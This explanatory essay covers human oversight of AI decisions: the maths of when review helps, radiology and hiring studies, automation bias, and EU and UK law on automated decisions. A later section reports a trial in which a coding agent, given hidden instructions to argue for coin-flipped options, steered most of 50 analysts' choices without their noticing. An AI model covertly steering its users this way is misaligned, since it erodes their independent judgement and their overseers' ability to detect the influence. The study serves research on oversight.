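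In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one. By the inequality, review therefore reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. A hospital can test this by asking experts to judge only the cases where the reviewer and the system disagreed. With more than two possible answers, the rule is stricter because a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

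Urging reviewers to be more vigilant may not help. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out evidence of a problem from everything else on the screen. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will tend to raise both the hit rate, d, and the false alarm rate, f. To raise d without raising f, the reviewer needs better evidence, such as a trustworthy estimate of the software's uncertainty, or more skill in interpreting evidence.

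In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers, presents a hypothetical program that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If a doctor overrode every diagnosis that differed from their own, the error rate would rise from 10% to 20%. The doctor can improve on the program only by recognising when their own diagnosis is better, without knowing the correct one.

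An institution can make human review more likely to help by sending people only the doubtful cases. The reviewer in the table would reduce errors in a group where one answer in five is wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from such a set made more accurate decisions. However, nobody reviews the cases in which the system is confident and wrong.

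The inequality also weights all errors equally, though they seldom do equal harm. A missed clot can kill a patient, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. If each error the reviewer caught were ten times as harmful as each one they added, the reviewer with the 5% system would prevent far more harm than they caused, even though they caught 30 errors and added 47. Review could also do more harm than good when most overrides were right, if the added errors were the serious ones.

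Some harms do not show up in an accuracy score. Two systems can have the same error rate even though one makes most of its mistakes about a single group of people. Someone refused a loan may also want a person to explain the refusal and hear an objection. An institution could reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to address these problems, but it would then have to choose and train reviewers for that purpose. In-Mind recommends deciding the reviewers' purpose first, because finding errors, explaining decisions and hearing objections are different jobs.

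### A test on 32,501 lung scans

Supporters of human oversight can point to a case in which review worked. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, published the study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that they reviewed 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, taken over 18 months, and that software from the company Aidoc agreed with the radiologists on 97.8% of them.

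Expert chest radiologists judged the disagreements, siding with the original radiologist in 88.7% of cases and with the AI in 11.3%, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. Across about 715 disagreements, this means the original radiologists corrected roughly 635 of the software's errors and made about 80 of their own. They wrongly overrode only about one in 400 of the software's correct answers, so their review comfortably passes the test.

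Separating the two kinds of error still leaves the balance favourable. Radiologists found 483 clots that the software had missed, 15% of all confirmed cases. Iversen notes that they were also right in 85.6% of the cases where only the software reported a clot. This implies that they dismissed about 25 real clots, far fewer than the 483 they found.

These figures do not give d, the share of the software's errors that radiologists catch, because the experts examined only disagreements and so did not count errors that the radiologist and the software shared, such as a clot both missed. This does not affect the comparison with the software working alone, since a shared error remains with or without review. According to an earlier conference report, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, the AI was right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the published figure.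 Review would pass the test with either figure. The researchers recommended a standing process for checking disagreements, which would let the hospital learn from its radiologists' mistakes as well as the software's.

The result also depends on the radiologists' job. The hospitals used the software to help sort urgent scans, and radiologists still read the scans themselves. They had the full images and years of training in the diagnosis, so their epistemic access was far better than that of a manager who sees only a score. The World Economic Forum's article moves from these radiologists to a bank manager who is accountable for a lending model, but the study offers little evidence about whether she could recognise a wrong credit decision.

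Even for the same diagnosis, AI can be more accurate than radiologists. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) covers scans of 3,316 patients, with radiologists and AI disagreeing in 95 cases. Radiologists missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23, while radiologists reported 9 clots that were not there and the AI reported 2. The AI was therefore right in most of the disagreements. These radiologists were not reviewing the AI's answers, but if a hospital had let their reports override it, there would have been more errors than with the AI alone.

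A hospital cannot tell how well its radiologists oversee an AI just by counting overrides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, which would lower f. Or they may have developed automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even against the available evidence, which would lower d. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

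### Public trust in human review

People are more willing to accept a decision by AI if a person is involved, even when that person makes the decision worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had done in a mathematics test. Participants chose to get each estimate from a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

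Participants who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. Participants who had it were also more confident in their predictions, but less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4. The pattern of adjustments is more worrying than this small difference. Participants changed 64% of the more accurate estimates but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, and they changed the bad estimates by less. They altered most of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they could not tell which ones were badly wrong. They were not experts, had no more information than the model and received no feedback, so trained reviewers with better evidence might do better.

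The public cannot usually see whether a reviewer is any good. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. A clinician's presence made people about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, compared with 11 points for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The descriptions stated whether a clinician was present, but not whether the clinician would check the diagnosis or could correct it. Bracic and colleagues warn that clinicians have limited ability to oversee medical AI.

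*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a December 2025 review, found sixteen articles suggesting that people trust medical AI more when a professional validates its output. The wording of a label may also affect trust. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), an experiment on how people judge comments from different sources, the average trust rating was 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for "AI". The last two ratings are close enough that adding "Human" after "AI" may have made no difference.

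People have sensible reasons to trust a program's decisions when a doctor reviews them. In-Mind explains that they may expect the doctor to notice unusual circumstances, explain a diagnosis, listen to an objection or take responsibility if something goes wrong. This trust is misplaced if the doctor cannot understand the program's reasons or has no authority to change its decisions. A hospital could then gain patients' confidence by adding a doctor who makes no difference to their care, and would have less reason to find out whether the review works.

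The patients in the survey also cared about how good the AI was. Bracic and colleagues found that, compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner made patients more likely to choose a visit by about as much as having a clinician in the room did. An AI better than a specialist raised that likelihood by more than 32 percentage points. Outside a survey, patients rarely get this information about the AI used in their care.

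## What the law requires of human reviewers

European law has two tests for human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so a dispute under it depends on whether a person took part. Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not apply yet, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. If a bank clerk reads every credit score before refusing a loan, that involvement may take the refusal outside Article 22, even if the clerk could never recognise a wrong score.

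### Decisions that a machine makes alone

As early as 1978, a French law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have a legal effect on a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still leave such a decision to a machine if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision, so a human gets involved only after the decision and only if the person asks.

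In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaching this article. Uber's software had suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, had passed on complaints from more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

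The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could pay someone to approve whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities tried to close it in 2017 with guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". In 2019 the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). Agreement alone is weak evidence of a token review, since the Northwell Health radiologists nearly always agreed with their software after reading the scans themselves.

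Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments then appear to have dropped the change from their draft, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this in March. In October, Rijo still described the original wording as the law.

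### When a score counts as a decision

Often one company calculates a credit score and another uses it to refuse a loan. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender turned down someone with a poor record at SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm to applicants came from lenders' independent choices. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

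The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank usually would not have one.

After this ruling, an institution cannot escape Article 22 simply by having a clerk review the score before refusing an application. If the clerk almost always follows the score, the score counts as the decision. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A lender is probably safe if its staff weigh the score against payslips and an interview, but probably not if they are allowed to depart from the score and almost never do.

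### The explanation a person is owed

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency could, for example, tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but handing over a formula would not be enough.

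Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to give an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. A company that makes this claim has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), this right is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision. It can also help a reviewer, because a customer who learns that her score depended on a bill recorded as unpaid can prove that she paid it. But only the customer receives the explanation, and only if she asks. The ruling does not ensure that the phone operator's own staff understand the scores they act on.

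### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect in February 2026. In March, the UK regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

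The ICO expects reviewers to assess a decision while their review can still affect the outcome, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and other factors behind the decision. They must do this for every decision about a person, because spot checks would leave some people's cases unreviewed. People who only designed the system or entered the data do not count as human reviewers.

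The ICO gives the example of a manager who looks at an employee's clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness. The manager can see the records the software used and judge whether a warning is fair. That would be much harder with only a prediction of the employee's productivity, and the ICO warns that reviewers can find this kind of profiling difficult to explain or challenge.

Dutch guidance from July 2025 also requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take into account, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This gives reviewers a way to improve on the software, an opportunity that participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment lacked.

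Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. British companies may let software make most significant decisions alone if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health data. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO calls the UK approach a shift from a prohibition to a right of challenge. The ICO also distinguishes "involvement", which comes before a decision, from "intervention", a review that a person can request afterwards.

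The ICO had not finalised its guidance on automated decisions by November 2026, when the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about hiring software and found that they often relied on the software without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

### What Article 14 adds

The AI Act goes into more detail about what reviewers must be capable of. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

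- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

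Most of these abilities concern the overseer's knowledge and power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The list leaves out another condition, fitting intentions, so a recruiter in a hurry could have all five abilities and still approve every ranking.

The second item is weaker than it looks, because a person can know that they tend to trust the software and still trust it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty of awareness, and question whether the Act should have regulated the bias itself. They also point out that this duty falls mainly on the provider, although the bias depends partly on the workplace where another organisation uses the system. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both organisations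 accountable.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act forbids anyone to act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks should make it harder for either person to leave the work to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found in a hiring system with two overseers. However, national or EU law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that the rule would be disproportionate. A false match could do some of its worst damage in these authorities' work, by leading to an arrest or deportation.

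None of this is binding yet. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU passed the Digital Omnibus's changes to the AI Act separately from the rest of the package because the original deadlines were close, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains.

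### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some leave officials free to override the machine, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. All assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests otherwise.

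Green's second criticism is that these policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. If the official cannot do the job, the public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult the risk-scoring program COMPAS when sentencing, partly because judges remained free to disagree with it. This safeguard works only if judges can tell when a score is wrong.

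The first criticism has exceptions, since Northwell's radiologists did improve on their software. Green's description probably better fits a benefits officer who has only a risk score and a few minutes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, now shares much of Green's concern. EDPS (2025) lists several assumptions about oversight as over-optimistic, including that operators know what to do, can do it and want to.

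In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They asked 528 members of the public to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these "applicants". The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right or how much that applicant had repaid.

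About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

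Even when an AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the advice still influenced enough choices to change which groups did well. The professionals' involvement did not stop the discrimination, even though they were free to decide, had the same facts about applicants as the AI and often went against its advice. A regulator checking for token review would have found little sign of it.

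The experiment is less conclusive about people whose assigned job is to prevent discrimination. Participants were not paid extra for fairness, and the generic AI predicted performance correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair one, so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the generic AI despite the warning. Real employers can create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

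### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that the law should require proof that reviewers are effective, as Green's own proposal does. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

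Article 14 could support a similar requirement, because it demands that people can oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle the requirement for effective oversight. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers attended a course on automation bias. Finding out whether the overseers catch errors requires testing them on cases with known answers and counting the errors they correct and the ones they add.

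Such a trial costs more, and its result holds only for similar conditions. Reviewers who pass with 20 cases a day may fail with 200, and a software update can change which mistakes they need to look for. The provider cannot test every condition before selling the system, so the hospital, bank or agency that uses it would have to do much of the work. That is a reason to require trials first where a wrong decision would do serious harm and be hard to reverse.

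Even a successful trial would answer only part of Green's criticism. If reviewers reliably corrected a program that selects welfare claimants for fraud investigations, citizens could still object to the government ranking them by suspicion. Green therefore wants agencies to justify the algorithm itself as well as the oversight.

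## Why people defer to machine advice, and when they should

Deference means adopting a system's answer because the system gave it, without judging the matter oneself. From the outside, it can look like automation bias or complacency. Suppose software tags a brain scan "normal" and a radiologist signs the report. A radiologist who had no time to read the scan and relied on the tag was deferring. One who saw a shadow but dismissed it because of the tag showed automation bias. One who missed the shadow after only glancing at the scan, because the software is usually right, was complacent, which means checking a system less than the risk calls for.

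A person is justified in relying on a system if they have good reason to think it is more likely than they are to be right in cases like the one at hand. A junior doctor on a night shift who isn't trained to read brain scans may do best to defer to well-tested software until a radiologist arrives. Automation bias, by contrast, is a mistake in reasoning even when the answer turns out to be right.

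DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which doctors showed something close to automation bias. They assessed a treatment for an invented disease after an AI had wrongly sorted the patients into "highly sensitive" and "lowly sensitive" groups. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for everyone, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. In another, patients recovered at the same rate with or without the treatment, but the doctors still thought it had an effect. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. Trust in the AI may not explain all of this. The AI also recommended more doses for the patients it had labelled highly sensitive, and people who often see a treatment followed by a recovery tend to credit the treatment.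 The lead author, Aranzazu Viñas, attributes the mistake partly to this "causal illusion".

### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. If someone is handling several tasks at once and every check on an automated system confirms that it is working, they check it less and spend the time where it seems more useful. They then see fewer of the system's errors, so their experience gives them even less reason to check.

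In the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review, complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice did not eliminate it. In some of these experiments, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. People whose system was equally reliable throughout noticed fewer of its failures than people whose system varied between high and low reliability.

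The more accurate a system is, the less often checking it turns up an error. At 20 cases an hour, the reviewer from the earlier break-even table would catch an error about every 25 minutes with the system that is wrong in 20% of cases, but only about every eight hours with the one that is wrong in 1%. Checking the better system less is partly sensible because there is less to find, but a reviewer who has stopped looking will not notice if the system gets worse.

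In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment that predates the current generation of AI, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* concludes that managers should measure how well people and AI perform together, because a more accurate AI does not guarantee a better joint result. The experiment is not a reason to buy worse software, because the recruiters' AI left plenty for an alert person to correct, and inattention does less harm when the software is far more accurate than its user.

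Having an answer available can also stop people from asking whether they know enough to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, people almost never declined, even when the advice appeared without their asking for it. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people follow the AI less and decline more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. The experiments show that people with AI advice can fail to decline when doing so would have kept them from giving a wrong answer. They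 do not show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the advice was wrong by design.

People also reject good advice. In an experiment reported in DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), 372 Danish general practitioners estimating a patient's risk of urinary tract infection found an AI diagnosis less convincing than an equally good rapid test. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses an AI that outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they frequently overrode the AI when it was confident. They needed to know in which cases to trust it, so general advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would not have helped them much.

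### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions (*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, Anthropic, 2026). Many of these are judgement calls, on which the evidence allows more than one defensible answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changes (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic, October 2026).

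The analysts worked for an invented farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate from observational data how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board had set a threshold of roughly 3% to 4%. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and faced five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

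| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

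In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip, and none guessed.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. We would expect 50% by chance if the agent had no influence. When the agent argued against a side that analysts had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than analysts the agent agreed with.

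The agent had this effect without deceiving anyone. It argued for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 77% of decisions it stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the psychological effect by which the first number or proposal in a discussion pulls later ones towards it. (Cognitive forcing, which has people record their own answer first, is aimed at this moment.)

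### Influence when no answer is correct

Researchers usually say that people over-rely on a system when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that these definitions assume a correct answer. An analyst can count each farm equally or weight farms by production without making an error, so accepting the agent's advice on this choice cannot be overreliance. The break-even test for human review does not apply either, because there are no errors for a reviewer to catch or introduce.

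It is still possible to measure whether the advice changed the choice, and the trial used a coin flip for this reason. Suppose the agent's position determines the analyst's choice in a share c of decisions, and the analyst would choose the same option regardless in the rest. In those remaining decisions, the analyst agrees with the coin half the time by luck. Total agreement is then

c + (1 − c)/2.

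If agreement is 86%, c is 72%, which matches the 72-point effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report. So the coin determined nearly three-quarters of these decisions, assuming no analyst chose an option just to contradict the agent.

Some of the influence that figure measures may not have been deference. An analyst who weighed a good argument and accepted it still used their own judgment, even if they would have accepted an equally good argument for the other side. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". But in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference than persuasion.

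The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if their agent favoured it, but the p-value was 0.069. This means a difference at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 50 people, the trial was too small to measure this effect precisely. It also did not establish that agents could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with the analysts' own estimates, where the estimated effect was 23 points with a p-value of 0.110.

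The agent may have had more influence on the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin's selections on the four analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. Those decisions affected the estimate, and the recommendation then depended largely on the board's threshold. An analyst could therefore make the final choice independently and still reach the recommendation that the coin's earlier selections favored. Bader's recruiter, who approves a shortlist that software has already ranked, is in a similar position.

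The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The other 85% were not necessarily hiding something, since people asked to justify a statistical method will naturally give reasons for it without saying who suggested those reasons. But a manager who read these justifications could not tell that the agent had supplied the reasons. Cornelißen also reports that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

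### How far the trial generalises

The agent in the trial was instructed to take a side. Ordinary agents are not, but they still favor some options. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who use the same model outside the trial would therefore probably get arguments for the same options, with no random assignment to reveal the effect.

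The study used a single task with synthetic data and lasted about an hour. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so someone who had spent years with the cooperative might have resisted more. Nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan before most of the work, but after 17 participants had started. These limitations would not easily account for a 72-point effect, but they leave its size in other workplaces unknown.

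Some analysts chose to do the task without the AI, and their work was worse. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Because the analysts chose whether to use the AI, the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that the agent prevented many errors, which would give an employer good reason to want analysts to use it. The employer's reviewers would then find few mistakes in the reports. If they looked only for mistakes, they would also miss the agent's influence, as Cornelißen observes, because there is nothing wrong with either option.

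Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect Anthropic's analysts. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) appears to conflict with this finding. Twenty professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and checked the agent's work closely, even if they finished less. The two results are compatible if expertise mainly helps people recognise wrong answers, because Iqbal's participants had wrong answers to find, while Anthropic's analysts were choosing between options that an expert could defend either way.

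Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A neuroscientist can reject every comment an AI makes on a grant proposal and still end up thinking about the problems it raised. Requarth cites an older experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it. Another study Requarth cites, on biased autocomplete suggestions, found that warning people beforehand made no difference to how much their opinions shifted. This is discouraging for the AI Act, which requires that overseers be helped to "remain aware" of automation bias.

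### The case for deferring

People still have good reason to follow a system they know is right more often than they are, because substituting their own judgement will usually make them less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument and finds it in the work of the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to human authorities. The argument's strongest conclusion is "preemptionism", the view that an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons. On this view, compromising between the two only mixes in the less reliable judgement.

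Let p be the system's accuracy and q the person's. If the person substitutes their own answer in a share s of cases, without any insight into which cases the system gets wrong, the combined accuracy is

p − s(p − q).

As long as p is greater than q, every substitution lowers expected accuracy, and the loss grows with the gap between them. In medicine this gap can be very large. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians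 47%. A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis in a quarter of the hard cases, without being able to tell which diagnoses were wrong, would reduce accuracy from 83% to about 71%.

The gap would probably be smaller in some clinics, because the physicians in the study were generalists, who might send such patients to a specialist, and because a simulated patient does not have to be examined. But these differences give a generalist little reason to prefer their own diagnosis in a case like those in the study.

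Deferring to the system's answer does not make the doctor's own opinion useless, however. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis in which both answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right with probability

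(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

The system is still more likely to be right than the doctor, but its answer is now much less certain, and the doctor's disagreement shows that the patient may need another test. If a second doctor of the same ability independently agrees with the first, the probability that the system is right falls to 36%. A preemptionist would have ignored this information. The doctors must form their opinions before they see the system's answer, though, or their mistakes will no longer be independent of it.

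Lange defends a "total evidence" view, on which a reliable system's output is a weighty reason that people add to their own. In practice, this means deferring unless one of four things is true:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

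This is closer to preemptionism than the name suggests. In an ordinary case, where none of the four exceptions applies, the user defers, but unlike in preemptionism, the user has to keep watching for exceptions. Lange also sets a high standard for the systems that deserve such deference, including sustained accuracy and continuing checks on reliability, and thinks that few current ones meet it, though some medical imaging software comes close.

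### Cases the average hides

A system that is accurate on average can still be very bad at some kinds of cases. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time on common cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 18% of the time on rare ones, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds should defer only on the common cases. If the doctor can tell the two kinds apart, the doctor and system together will be right about 96% of the time. If the doctor can't, deferring on every case is still better than never deferring, because the system is right 90% of the time overall and the doctor only 80%.

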